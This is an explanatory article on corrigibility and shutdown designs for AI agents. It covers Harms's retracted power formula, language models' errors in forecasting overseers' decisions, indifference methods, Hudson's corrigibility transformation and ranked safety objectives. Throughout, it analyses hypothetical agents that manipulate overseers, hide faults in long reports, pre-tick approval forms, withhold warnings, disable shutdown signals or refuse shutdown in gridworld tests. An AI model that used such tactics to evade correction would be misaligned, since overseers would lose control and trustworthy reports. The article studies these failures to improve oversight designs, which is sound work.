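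This change also makes the forecast much easier. In the panel example, an agent that knew the current split was 80/20 would forecast about 80/20 for the next minute, so leaving people alone would score close to 1. But the shorter comparison can miss slow influence. If the agent moved one member in a hundred at a time, each step would have a similarity of 0.99, so the agent would take any step that increased empowerment by slightly more than 1%. Thirty such steps would bring the panel to 50/50. A message that changed people's values only the next day might not count at all. Harms suggested adding a weaker penalty for manipulating people at other times, which would require longer forecasts again.

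One reader had doubted earlier claims that corrigibility would let designers avoid having to understand human values, and saw the formula as a sign that the doubt was justified. Harms conceded that the agent would need at least a rough understanding of people's values to avoid disrupting them, but said designers would not have to supply it in advance.

Another reader suggested that the agent could do what the person currently wants, including what they want their future values to be. Harms replied with the example of a person who wishes on Monday that they will want to exercise on Tuesday, but does not trust an AI to rearrange their brain. An agent serving the underlying wish might rearrange it anyway. Harms thinks the agent should follow the person's instructions instead, even if the mistrust is unjustified, because an agent that acts on its own estimate of what people want may override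 what they say when that estimate is wrong.

### The minus sign

Harms found the flaw that led to the retraction while working on a toy problem at a reader's request. The flaw comes from the subtracted term in the definition of power. The agent can increase power by making the first term larger, which means obeying people, or by making the second term as low as possible.

Harms shows that a sufficiently powerful agent could do both. It would compare the person's choice with their real values, obey the choice if the two didn't match, and otherwise make the outcome as bad as possible by the standards of most values.

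Suppose that Alice's servants follow this policy and can read her values from her body language, that her order always names her favourite food, and that a spoiled meal is worth −100 to her. In the first term of the formula, the order comes from v but the body language fits v′. The servants see the mismatch and bring what she ordered, which is worth 80. In the second term, the order and the body language both fit v′, so they spoil the meal. Her measured power is 80 − (−100) = 180, compared with 67 for servants who simply obey. (These figures ignore the rare cases in which v and v′ happen to be the same.) The real Alice's orders match her values, so she gets a spoiled meal every time.

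This flaw is separate from errors in the human model. Harms's derivation assumes that people's choices reveal their values exactly and that the agent can tell when the two match. An agent with a perfect human model could follow the policy without a mistake, while one with a poor model might be unable to carry it out. The similarity factor doesn't protect against the flaw, because the servants can spoil a meal without changing what Alice likes. Conversely, removing the minus sign would not correct a wrong forecast of V₀.

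The most obvious fix is to delete the subtracted term and maximize the first one. Harms worries that the agent would then respond to an ambiguous instruction by acting on the values typical in the fixed distribution. If most of those values would favour an agent with more power, the agent might accumulate power until someone clarified the instruction. A reader proposed replacing the fixed distribution with a learned estimate of the short-term goals people tend to have. That might make the agent's guesses more sensible, but it would also make the power term depend on a model of what people want.

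Harms also considered comparing the choice with another randomly drawn set of values, so that the agent could not exploit its knowledge of the real ones. That version is more complicated, keeps the minus sign and no longer matches the ordinary idea of power. Harms kept the formula only as a cautionary tale.

### The case for corrigibility without the formula

Harms still defends the broader proposal of training an AI to have corrigibility as its only goal. He argues that corrigibility is simpler than human values and that people may be able to recover if training produces an AI that is only nearly corrigible. For example, an agent whose model of humans was slightly wrong might help its overseers find the error. Adding other goals would give the agent reasons to resist correction.

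The retraction also weakened the argument about near misses. Harms had compared corrigibility to a basin that an almost corrigible agent would roll into as people fixed its flaws. Jeremy Gillen, an alignment researcher, persuaded Harms that fixing the remaining flaws might require a very different design. Harms now also expects the visible signs of problems to disappear before the problems do. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, Harms calls corrigibility the most plausible route to building superintelligent AI without losing control, while Gillen doubts that attempting it would improve such a system's behaviour early enough.

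In the 2024 proposal, Harms said it would be better for developers to train agents to imitate carefully chosen examples of corrigible behaviour than to build training around the formula. One reader worried that such examples might mix several incompatible ideas of manipulation. Harms suggested starting with uncontroversial examples from a narrow set of tasks and training the agent to stay passive elsewhere.

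The research plan in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025), published some months before the retraction, included both approaches. One of its five training methods would reward agents according to a formal measure of corrigibility, for which the plan cites Harms's earlier work. Another would train them on examples, including one in which an agent finds a refrigerator door open and doesn't know whether its overseer left it that way on purpose. The agent closes the door, since the overseer can easily open it again but can't save spoiled food, and then reports what it did. The agent needs to judge which mistake would be easier to undo, which takes much less knowledge of the overseer than forecasting V₀.

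In an interview with Wilbin recorded in October 2025, Harms called the plan "extremely dangerous" and said it would be much wiser to slow AI development if possible. Harms also said that essentially no experiments had followed the proposal.

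## Language models as forecasters of human decisions

An agent built on a language model would probably use that model to forecast what its overseers will decide. Such forecasts are usually better than guessing, but they tend to portray people as more rational and more alike than they are. They are also less accurate for one person than for a group.

### Choices between gambles

*Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested five models from 2024: GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and two sizes of Llama 3. The models predicted people's choices between two gambles, such as $5 for certain or a 50% chance of $10. The researchers compared these predictions with real choices on 9,831 such problems, each answered by at least 15 people.

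The stronger models, when they reasoned step by step, predicted that people would nearly always pick the gamble with the higher expected value (its average payoff over many plays). GPT-4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with that rule, while people's real choices had a correlation of 0.48 with it. The correlation between GPT-4o's predictions and the real choices was 0.61.

An agent that forecasts like this overestimates its overseers' rationality. In a sample of problems, the step-by-step answers did not vary when the researchers repeated the question, which corresponds to a noise level of zero. The forecast probability of shutdown would then always be 0 or 1. With λ = 10, an act would incur a penalty of 10 if it changed the forecast from shutdown to continuing and no penalty otherwise, regardless of how much it actually swayed the overseers.

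Without step-by-step reasoning, the predictions were less rational but not clearly more accurate. The correlation between GPT-4 Turbo's predictions and the real choices fell from 0.64 to 0.60. In some cases the model seemed to ignore probabilities, so an agent using it might predict that a person would react the same way to a 1% risk of brake failure as to a 50% risk.

Designers might not notice these errors when they read the forecasts. Liu and colleagues also showed the models 47 choices and asked what each chooser preferred. GPT-4o's conclusions correlated at 0.97 with those people drew from the same choices, because people also overestimate how rational others are.

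Bini and colleagues (2026) found that as models become larger and more advanced, they answer more like people on questions about preferences, but often give the rational answer on questions about beliefs. Shutdown decisions involve both, so a model with this pattern might correctly predict how overseers weigh safety against punctuality, yet fail to predict that they will misjudge the chance of a fault. Bini and colleagues studied the models' own answers, not their forecasts of people, but in the gambling experiments the models' answers and forecasts were similar.

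The error also depends on which language model the agent uses. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (2025), GPT and Gemini models avoided risk more than people did, while Claude and DeepSeek models sought it. If these tendencies carried over into forecasts, agents using different models could calculate different penalties for the same message to the same overseers.

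### A model trained on human choices

Designers could instead train a model on what people actually do. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduces Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices.

The paper reports log-likelihoods, which convert into the typical probability (a geometric mean) that a model gave to the option a person really chose:

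| Test | Centaur | Llama before training | Specialised psychological models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 64% | 56% | 57% |
| Familiar task with a new story | 60% | 53% | 54% |
| Three options instead of two | 66% | 54% | 38% |
| Logical reasoning, a new subject | 19% | 15% | not tested |

Training helped in every row, including the three for kinds of task that Centaur was not trained on. The last row is much lower, though its questions may also have had more possible answers. Centaur's input usually included the person's earlier choices in the same experiment. A bus agent would have a similar record of its overseers' choices on routine mornings, but not in their first emergency.

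Critics dispute how far this success extends. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) agrees that Centaur predicts the next choice well, but reports that its behaviour differs systematically from people's when it generates a whole series of choices. Binz and colleagues had also run such simulations, and in one task Centaur's average score was close to people's (54.1 against 52.8). The disagreement matters most for a baseline in which the agent never acted, because that requires simulating months of decisions, while a stepwise baseline may require predicting only the next one.

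Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, replaced the original questions with the instruction "Please choose option A", but Centaur kept giving the correct answers to the original questions. In an interview with Live Science, Ding compared it to an overprepared student who has learned tricks for guessing the answers. A forecaster with this fault would miss manipulation through wording, because its forecast would hardly change when a report was reworded.

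Other objections concern how Centaur reaches its predictions. Pirolli and colleagues (2025), in *Not Even Wrong*, argue that it models behaviour without modelling cognition. This is not in itself a problem for a shutdown penalty, which needs only a forecast of behaviour, but it could become one in situations unlike the training data. For example, Jeffery Bowers and colleagues found that Centaur's short-term memory differs considerably from people's, according to the University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*. A model that is wrong about memory could misjudge how much overseers remember of a ten-page report, and therefore how a fault mentioned on page nine would affect their decision.

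A model can also match people's overall choices for the wrong reason. *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns* (2025) found that models learning from experience chose much as people do on average, but only because they gave too much weight to recent events. An agent with that flaw might correctly predict how often overseers usually shut it down and still overestimate how strongly they will react to a recent breakdown.

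### Groups and individuals

*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on how well they predict the distribution of a group's answers. Its 20 datasets include moral dilemmas, economic choices and opinion surveys. A perfect forecast scores 100, and an even split between the options scores 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and ten models scored below zero. If 90% of overseers would shut an agent down, an even split would be 40 percentage points off, and a forecast that scored 40 would be about 24 points off. With λ = 10, that 24-point error would shift the penalty by 2.4.

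Larger models scored better, but giving models more time to reason did not help. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, improved forecasts on questions where most people agree and worsened them where people disagree. A commercial assistant may therefore be least reliable at forecasting overseers' decisions when the overseers are divided, which is also when persuasion can change the most decisions.

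More recent models still have trouble predicting individuals. In *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour*, Ye, Huo and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and a smaller Qwen model with Chiron, a version of the Qwen model that they had trained on human data. Each model was given part of a person's record, such as survey answers or online posts, and had to predict the rest.

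| Measure | Four general models | Chiron |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers about individuals, 29 subject areas | 38–42% | 50% |
| Correct answers in four areas outside the prediction training | 31–37% | 39% |
| Correct direction of an experiment's effect | 79–83% | 90.5% |
| Average error in the size of that effect (Cohen's d) | 0.80–3.90 | 0.22 |

Many of the questions had more than two possible answers, so these percentages would probably be higher for a yes-or-no decision about shutdown. But Chiron's lead over the best general model shrank from at least about nine points to two in the unfamiliar areas.

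Testing a model of one person on familiar questions can make it look better than it is. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) reviews work on "digital twins", language models that imitate a particular person from a detailed record of their answers. One set of twins gave the right answer 72% of the time, or 88% of the human ceiling. On new material, the twins' responses had an average correlation of only about 0.20 with those of the people they imitated, and drifted towards the population average.

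A forecast that is accurate on average can still produce the wrong penalty when the agent talks to one overseer at a time. Suppose half of the bus overseers are deferential, and reassuring advice lowers the probability that they choose shutdown by 0.6, while the other half ignore advice. An agent that uses the average forecast for everyone expects a fall of 0.3 and calculates a penalty of 3 each time. The correct penalty is 6 with a deferential overseer and zero with the others, so the agent counts only half of its manipulation of deferential overseers and is penalized for manipulation that doesn't happen with the rest.

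### Too little variation between people

Ye and colleagues also had the models estimate people's personality traits from their Reddit posts. The frontier models' scores varied only about 40% as much as people's ratings of themselves. In one simulated experiment, each of these models gave answers that did not vary between participants in a pair of conditions.

An agent that underestimates the differences between its overseers makes much the same mistake as one that underestimates their noise. Suppose the members of a large panel never err but differ in their opinion of the agent. Their values of U follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2, but the model uses 0.8. One member, chosen at random, decides each day.

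| Average U before and after a message | Real fall in shutdown probability | Forecast fall | Correct penalty | Calculated penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 0 | 0.191 | 0.394 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
| +2 to +3 | 0.092 | 0.006 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the top row, the model places the members close to the point of indecision, so a small shift seems to change many decisions. In the bottom row, the model leaves out the minority who would still have stopped the agent, so its estimate omits nearly all of the message's influence.

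### Predicting the effect of a message

A shutdown penalty depends on how much a decision changes, which may be harder to predict than the decision itself. The best evidence comes from forecasts of experiments in which people saw different messages. GPT-4 predicted the results of 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Bickley, a researcher at Queensland University of Technology, explains that GPT-4 ranked the treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones.

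Designers cannot correct the penalties just by lowering λ, because the forecasts are not all too large by the same factor. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, the general models' forecast effects correlated with the real ones at between 0.54 and 0.70. The models also predicted effects where none existed. They correctly identified only two to five comparisons with no significant effect, while Chiron identified 14. An agent with this tendency would often calculate penalties for harmless messages.

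Advice may sway overseers only in some circumstances, such as on busy mornings. Language models seem worse at predicting such conditional effects than simple ones. According to *The AI interviewer*, Cui and colleagues used GPT-4 to repeat 154 psychology experiments and reproduced 76% of the simple effects but only 47% of the interactions, in which one factor changed the effect of another.

A language model may also predict the direction in which people's choices change without capturing why they change. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, gave 12 models, including GPT 5.4, a choice between a standard product and a premium one. Like people, every model chose the premium product more often when the prompt framed the purchase as a pleasure instead of a practical necessity. According to a theory of human choice, the pleasure framing makes buyers care more about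 quality and less about price. The researchers could measure these two changes in ten of the models, and only 26% of the combinations of model and framing produced both.

If a forecaster had the same weakness, it might correctly predict that a friendly tone makes overseers more lenient but not which faults they would then overlook. It could underestimate how much the tone affects their judgment of a dangerous fault and overestimate the effect for a trivial one. However, Sun and colleagues tested the models' own choices against the theory and did not ask the models to forecast what real buyers would choose.

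Better forecasts of influence would also make manipulation easier. Bickley notes that GPT-4 could identify social media posts likely to make people less willing to get vaccinated against COVID. An agent could use the same ability to find the message most likely to persuade its overseers, so the penalty would have to outweigh what the agent gains by choosing a more persuasive message.

### How people supervise AI agents

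No study appears to have tested how well language models forecast shutdown decisions. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*. They recorded 20 people using an AI agent for 400 web tasks, such as finding a flight, and asked models to predict at each step whether the user would step in. Users mostly stepped in to correct mistakes or enforce a preference. Some stopped the agent before it made an error that they might not be able to undo.

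People intervened in about one in seven steps in the test data, so always predicting "no intervention" was right 85.3% of the time. GPT-4o was right 74.1% of the time, and Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro were each right 68.1% of the time. After training on the recorded tasks, the open model Gemma 27B also reached 85.3%, but unlike the constant forecast, it predicted some of the interventions.

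The constant forecast would be useless for computing a penalty because it puts the probability of a stop at zero whatever the agent does. No act can lower that probability, so every penalty is zero. Shutdowns will probably be rarer than these interventions, which would make the constant forecast look even more accurate. Designers therefore need to check forecast probabilities against real frequencies instead of counting correct predictions.

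Some users rarely stepped in, others did so often, and some took over late and finished the task themselves. Models trained on one group generally predicted that group best. Guo and colleagues left the most hands-off users out of the prediction test because those users had never intervened. An agent with such an overseer would have no stops to learn from, and couldn't tell whether the overseer was content or inattentive.

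A model can predict a person's decisions much more accurately when it has a record of their earlier ones. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people what personal data they would let an agent share in a series of situations. Their model predicted 85.1% of the decisions correctly when it could use the person's earlier ones, and 66.9% when it couldn't. But the situations were hypothetical and no agent was trying to influence the answers, so a model that predicts these decisions well might still misjudge the effect of persuasion.

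Approval also depends on things the agent may not observe. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described paying less attention as permission requests became familiar, and another said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish. A third said they had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) raises the possibility that developers who watch an agent's output, ready to interrupt it, review its approval requests less closely.

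These accounts suggest that a forecast based on an overseer's first month could be wrong by the sixth. The agent might contribute to the change in the overseer's behavior by sending so many routine requests that the overseer stops reading them. A model built on the assumption of constant attention would not count this as influence. It could also miss decisions made before any request arrives. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that developers begin overseeing an agent while they configure it and plan its work.

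Simulated overseers can hide the problem. In their office-task experiment, Overman and Bayati prompted the language model playing the human to oversee whenever an action was risky or the task needed clarification. An agent trained with this partner would have little reason to expect an overseer who approves requests in a hurry.

### A test of shutdown forecasts

To test the forecasts a penalty relies on, researchers would have to collect real decisions from people supervising an agent. Participants could oversee a scheduling agent over several weeks and decide each day whether to let it continue. On some days the agent would have a fault that justified stopping it. The researchers would randomly vary whether participants saw engineers' records alone, an honest report, a selective report, or an honest report with "continue" already ticked on the form.

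Before each decision, the language model would give a probability of shutdown for that person under all four conditions. The researchers would keep these forecasts from both the participants and the agent, so that neither could act on them. They could then measure several kinds of error:

- The forecast for people who saw only the engineers' records, compared with their actual shutdown rate, would test the baseline.
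- The forecast difference between two conditions, compared with the real difference, would test the estimate of influence. With about 770 decisions in each condition, the margin of error on the real difference would be at most 5 percentage points.
- Forecasts that used a person's own record, compared with forecasts that used only the group average, would test knowledge of individuals.
- Faults and messages of a kind missing from the earlier records would test unfamiliar situations.

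A test of the forecasts would have to use real people as participants. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska et al., 2026) points out that researchers have little guidance on when simulated participants support valid conclusions about human behaviour. A simulated overseer based on the forecasting model could also share that model's errors and make inaccurate forecasts look accurate.

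Messages chosen by the researchers would still make the test too easy, because an agent facing a penalty would look for messages whose influence the model underestimates. Suppose 100 equally useful messages each lower the probability of shutdown by 0.20, and the model's forecasts of this reduction are correct on average, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The agent picks the message with the lowest forecast, which will typically be about 0.075. With λ = 10, the penalty is 0.75 instead of 2. The researchers would also need to let an agent choose messages under the penalty, show those messages to new participants and measure the effect on their shutdown decisions.

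## Shutdown designs that rely less on forecasting the overseer

If an agent searches for messages whose influence its human model underestimates, it will usually find some. Designers can check each message against several human models, or change the agent's goal so that it gains less by influencing the shutdown decision.

### The largest charge from several models

A cautious designer could calculate the shutdown penalty with several human models and apply the largest result. For example, the designer could use two models of the bus overseers, with noise levels of 0.5 and 2, and take both forecasts for each penalty from the same model. The table shows how much three messages lower the probability of shutdown at those two levels and at a level of 1, which neither model assumes.

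| Change in U | Fall at β = 0.5 | Fall at β = 1 | Fall at β = 2 | Larger of the two models' forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to +1 | 0.762 | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.762 |
| −4 to −2 | 0.018 | 0.101 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
| −2 to −1 | 0.101 | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.109 |

If the true noise level is 0.5 or 2, the penalty is never too small. With λ = 10, the penalty for the message that moves U from −4 to −2 is now 1.50, compared with 0.18 under the model that uses only a noise level of 0.5. The larger penalty is enough to stop the agent from sending the message in the earlier example, where the message also earned 0.5 units directly.

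The penalty can be too low even when the true noise level lies between the two models' levels. Overseers with a noise level of 1 respond to a move from −2 to −1 more strongly than either model predicts, so the agent's penalty is 1.09 instead of 1.50. The green header is a worse case because neither model includes a response to colour, so the agent still isn't penalised for it.

Designers could add a third model in which colour matters, but if the overseers actually ignore colour, this would bring back the false penalty for the city's green house style. Adding a model can raise a penalty but never lower it. Even with only two models and a true noise level of 2, the report that moves U from −1 to +1 incurs a penalty of 7.62 instead of 2.45, and the agent withholds it. For nearly any action the agent might take, a large enough set would include a model that penalises it.

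The set also does not protect a baseline that designers compare with recorded responses. When the true noise level is 2, the larger penalty for silence is still 2.6, as in the worked example. The agent therefore gains by alarming its overseers, even though one of its models is exactly right.

The method works best when the models' errors are unrelated. In the earlier example of 100 messages that each lowered the probability by 0.20, an agent with one model could typically find a message with a forecast fall of about 0.075. If the penalty were instead based on the largest forecast from five models with independent errors, the lowest penalty would be for a fall of about 0.18. But five noisy-rationality models would all miss the header, and five language models trained on similar text may share many of their errors.

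### Compensating the agent for shutdown

A penalty leaves the agent's reason to avoid shutdown in place and sets a price on acting on it. Indifference methods try to remove the reason. Under utility indifference, the agent receives its normal reward if nobody asks it to stop. If somebody does, it receives its reward for shutting down plus

compensation = E[normal reward | no request] − E[shutdown reward | request]

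The bus agent expects 6 units from a day's work and nothing from a shutdown, so the compensation for a shutdown is 6. At a shutdown probability of 0.62, it expects 0.38 × 6 + 0.62 × 6 = 6 units, as it would at any other probability. The agent therefore gains nothing by sending a message that only makes shutdown less likely, and the designers can know this without forecasting p₀ or p₁.

Designers still need to worry about when shutdown requests come. Suppose the agent's work is worth 6 on good days and 0 on bad ones, the two are equally common, and the compensation for being shut down is the average value of the days without a request. If requests are unrelated to the kind of day, the compensation is 3 and the agent averages 3 a day. If the agent manipulates its overseers into shutting it down on exactly the bad days, the compensation rises to 6 and the agent receives 6 every day, twice as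 much as before.

Causal indifference closes this loophole. The agent chooses the policy that maximizes

E[normal reward | do(no request)] + E[shutdown reward | do(request)]

where "do" means that the agent imagines something outside its control fixing the request, whatever the agent has done. Good and bad days then count equally in the first term, and the agent can't improve it by timing the request. The second term makes the agent prepare for shutdown. If the shutdown reward is a large loss for failing to stop, the agent avoids creating other agents that would keep running. A utility-indifferent agent may create them, as Carey and Everitt point out, because it makes its early decisions as if no request will come.

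### What an indifferent agent may still do

Carey and Everitt prove that both rules can produce an agent that shuts down when it should, but the proofs assume that the actions an indifferent agent chooses will leave its overseer vigilant, which neither rule guarantees. In their example mentioned earlier, where a person may fail to ask for shutdown, manipulation earns the agent slightly more task reward, so both kinds of indifferent agent choose it. The average result is −1/4, compared with zero for immediate shutdown.

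The same thing could happen with the selective report that hides a current fault and lowers the probability of shutdown by 0.10. Suppose the report also saves the bus agent work worth 0.1 units. With a correct model, the shutdown penalty would be 1.00, which is more than the 0.70 the agent gains from saved work and avoided shutdowns. An indifferent agent gains nothing from avoiding shutdowns, but it still gains the 0.1, so it sends the report.

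*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (Holtman, 2021) achieves indifference by having the agent plan in an imagined world where its current reward function applies forever. In the paper's example, people can replace the agent's reward function through a terminal, and the agent must choose between making 10 paperclips and using the terminal to enter a function that gives a reward of 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. An ordinary agent would enter the new function. Holtman's agent makes the paperclips, because entering the function gains it nothing in the imagined world. If people do enter a new function, the agent plans with that one from then on.

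This agent is indifferent to the terminal's signal, but it might still dismantle the terminal for parts. Holtman suggests placing the terminal far from the factory and keeping a more accessible supply of scrap metal nearby. A bus agent could similarly assign the engineers who inspect it to urgent repairs because they are useful there, not to avoid inspection.

The imagined world also contains people whose requests have no effect. In one of Holtman's simulations, these people attack the agent because they have no working terminal, and this affects the agent's real-world behavior in counter-intuitive ways. *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference* (Taylor, 2016) traces a similar difficulty to the agent's odd beliefs about how the button relates to people's intentions. If the agent imagines that the button has failed to go down, it may expect people to resort to something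 else, such as bombs. Taylor considers telling people not to do this, but rejects the idea as brittle and unrealistic. So although a causally indifferent agent doesn't need to forecast whether overseers will ask it to stop, its plans may depend on what they would do after a request failed, and it is unlikely to have any records of that.

### No influence on average

Keeping the average outcome fixed does not always stop an agent from manipulating its reward. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that is about to play chess. A coin toss will decide whether it plays white or black, and it should then be rewarded if its own side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the reward for a white win with the reward for a black win, so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. Each reward still has a probability of one half, so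 by this measure the agent has influenced nothing. It swaps them anyway because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

Armstrong and colleagues want the agent to have no influence over what it should do, so they define its goal by what people would have said under some default course of action. For example, the agent could be told to follow the instruction that people would have put in an envelope if they had never switched it on. It would then gain nothing by writing its own instruction.

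One test of the idea used a simulated child who can ask its parents whether to become a banker, worth 10, or a doctor, worth 1. Each step subtracts 0.1. When both parents would say "doctor", an ordinary learning agent avoided asking and went straight for the money, which was worth −0.1 by the correct standard. An agent that followed what the mother would have said collected the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

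That second agent has no incentive to influence the mother's answer, but it relies entirely on a forecast of what she would say. If it were certain that she would say "banker" when she would really say "doctor", it would also pursue the money and score −0.1, and would have no reason to ask her first. The shutdown baseline has the same weakness.

### Hudson's corrigibility transformation

Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, converts an existing goal into one that accepts shutdown and other updates, without asking what people would have decided. The conversion has three parts:

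1. Along with each action, the agent chooses whether to accept or refuse any update that arrives through a designated channel. Refusing costs nothing.
2. The agent predicts how much reward it would earn under its original goal if it took the action and refused.
3. The agent's new reward for the action is that prediction, plus a small bonus if it chose to accept. The reward arrives as soon as the agent has chosen, and the agent ignores all later rewards.

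In Hudson's example, an agent on its way to a target must cross a tile that may send a shutdown request. A button elsewhere disables the request. The figures below use the settings from Hudson's experiment: 32 units for the target, a discount of 0.95 per step, a 90% chance of a request and a bonus of 8. The route lengths, 6 steps for the direct route and 10 via the button, are illustrative.

| Choice | Value under the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
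|---|---|---|
| Direct route, refuse | 23.5 | 23.5 |
| Direct route, accept | 2.4 | 31.5 |
| Via the button, refuse | 19.2 | 19.2 |
| Via the button, accept | 19.2 | 27.2 |

Under the original goal, the agent's best option is to go straight to the target and refuse shutdown. If designers forbid refusal, the detour becomes the best option, which is why Carey's hard-coded agent avoided its shutdown button. The transformed agent goes straight to the target and accepts any shutdown request. It gains nothing by provoking a request, because it gets the bonus for being willing to accept one, even if none comes.

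### The gridworld results

Hudson trained five versions of the agent 64 times each. The table covers the test in which only the designated channel could send a shutdown signal.

| Version | Disabled the signal | Refused shutdown | Accepted shutdown | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 0% | 86% | 8% | 89% |
| Reward of 2 for shutting down | 0% | 84% | 8% | 88% |
| Reward of 128 for shutting down | 0% | 83% | 9% | 89% |
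| Refusal impossible | 80% | 0% | 2% | 70% |
| Corrigibility transformation | 0% | 0% | 92% | 8% |

The tile sends its signal only 90% of the time, so acceptance could not go much higher than 92%. The version that could not refuse mostly disabled the signal instead. The comparison with the reward of 128 is less informative. In theory, an agent with that reward should step back onto the tile until it gets a signal, but none of the agents learned to. All five versions first practised on routes where they refused shutdown and then had only 1,024 further episodes, so the large reward might have had more effect with longer training.

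In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking a supervised unripe fruit usually triggered an update that made them stop wanting unripe fruit. The agent that could not refuse updates learned to avoid supervision. Where fruit was plentiful, it picked an average of 0.33 supervised fruits per test, against 7.8 for the standard agent, and its harvest of ripe fruit was a third smaller. The transformed agent received and accepted an update in 95% to 98% of tests. An agent given a large reward for updates did nearly as well where fruit was plentiful, but its rate fell to 74% where fruit was scarce.

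Hudson also described the transformed goal to language models in a prompt. The models became much less likely to disable a monitor that could shut them down or to hide their reasoning from it.

### When the transformation fails to protect the overseer

Hudson proves that the transformation works for any goal that does not include its own preservation as an end in itself. The transformed agent also performs as well as the original until the first request arrives, if each action has the same consequences whichever goal the agent has. People might treat the two agents differently, which would break this condition, though Hudson expects them to cooperate more with the agent that accepts correction.

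The protection covers only designated channels. In the tests where a second, undesignated signal could also shut the agent down, the agent was meant to disable that signal. If the official button jams and the overseer tries to pull the plug instead, the agent may therefore have good reason to stop them.

The transformation doesn't discourage the agent from preventing a request if doing so takes no extra effort. With two routes of equal length, the agent would earn 31.5 whether it went via the button or directly, so it might do either. Hudson therefore advises designers to make disrupting the channel take at least slightly more effort. This is practical for a switch behind a locked door, but much harder for a decision in someone's head. Ticking a box takes no more effort than leaving it empty, and the agent prefers to tick it if that also speeds up the review. Hudson acknowledges that an agent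 may prevent shutdown as a side effect of pursuing its task, and relies on the original goal to keep people informed.

The agent must also predict that refusing a request would lose it nothing, and that prediction depends on its model of humans. Suppose it expects that overseers might cut the power if it refused. In the example above, once the agent puts the chance of that response above about 21%, the direct route loses its advantage and the agent goes via the button instead. It does so even though it would have accepted the request and nobody would have touched the power supply. An agent that overestimates how forcefully people respond to refusal therefore has a reason to stop them from making the request.

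### Ranked safety objectives

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, the computer scientist Aran Nayebi divides the agent's goal into five objectives and ranks them:

1. Deference: wait for approval instead of acting or switching off.
2. Switch access: don't change the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: make no false statement.
4. Caution: keep a chosen set of other measures unchanged.
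5. Task: earn ordinary reward, within fixed limits.

Each objective has a weight, and the weights are far enough apart that success on the task can't compensate for violating a higher-weighted objective. For example, suppose the task reward ranges from −1 to 1, any irreversible act lowers the caution score by at least half a point, and the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1. A lie moves the truthfulness score, which has a weight of 6, from +1 to −1, which subtracts 12 units. The agent could gain at most 5 units on caution and 2 on the task from the lie, so lying always reduces its total score.

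Nayebi proves that, for a single round, an agent with such weights always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone and tells the truth. This holds regardless of how often the overseer makes mistakes or what each side can observe. Neither the off-switch game nor its partially observable version guarantees this. The practical drawback is that somebody has to approve everything the agent does.

A second proof covers multiple rounds and imperfectly learned objectives, but the paper's formulas imply that no set of weights meets its conditions unless each round counts for less than about a tenth as much as the one before. Hudson's gridworld agents used a factor of 0.95. The limit on failures also weakens quickly as rounds accumulate. If each round counts for a twentieth as much as the one before, ten rounds multiply the learning error by more than 500 billion, so the proof guarantees little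 for an agent that works for months.

None of the first three objectives, including the switch test described earlier, requires the agent to forecast what the overseer will decide. The agent can also check whether it waited and whether its statements match the facts. But under the task objective, the agent earns the reward for an action only if the overseer approves it. The agent therefore has a reason to choose, among true statements, the ones most likely to win approval, and it needs a human model to pick them.

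Ranking the objectives stops the agent from lying to its overseers, but gives it a motive to mislead them with accurate statements. The ten-page report with the postponed repairs on page nine would pass the truthfulness test because every sentence in it is accurate, and so would saying nothing. If the task reward doesn't count the postponements as a harm, the agent prefers to report them on page nine rather than page one, because an inattentive overseer then lets it continue.

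### Three acts under each design

The bus agent can be used to compare the designs directly. Suppose that U is −1, the true noise level is 2 and a day's work is worth 6 units. The agent considers three acts:

- It could write a true but one-sided message that moves U to +1. Writing it takes effort worth 0.1 units and has no other use.
- It could tick "continue" on the review form in advance, which saves 0.1 units of work and sways the overseers.
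- It could warn them of a fault they don't know about, at a cost of 0.1 units.

The two models used to compute the largest penalty again have noise levels of 0.5 and 2, and the task reward does not account for the fault.

| Design | One-sided message | Pre-ticked form | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest charge from two models | Not sent | Used | Not given |
| Utility or causal indifference | Not sent | Used | Not given |
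| Corrigibility transformation | Not sent | Used | Not given |
| Ranked objectives | Sent | Used | Not given |

The first three designs prevent the message. The first makes sending it a net loss for the agent, and the other two leave the agent no reason to send it. All four designs still let the agent tick the box on the form. The penalty doesn't cover the tick because neither model includes a preference for the default, and the ranked objectives don't rule it out because a tick is not a false statement. The other two designs remove the agent's incentive to avoid shutdown, but it still ticks the box to save work.

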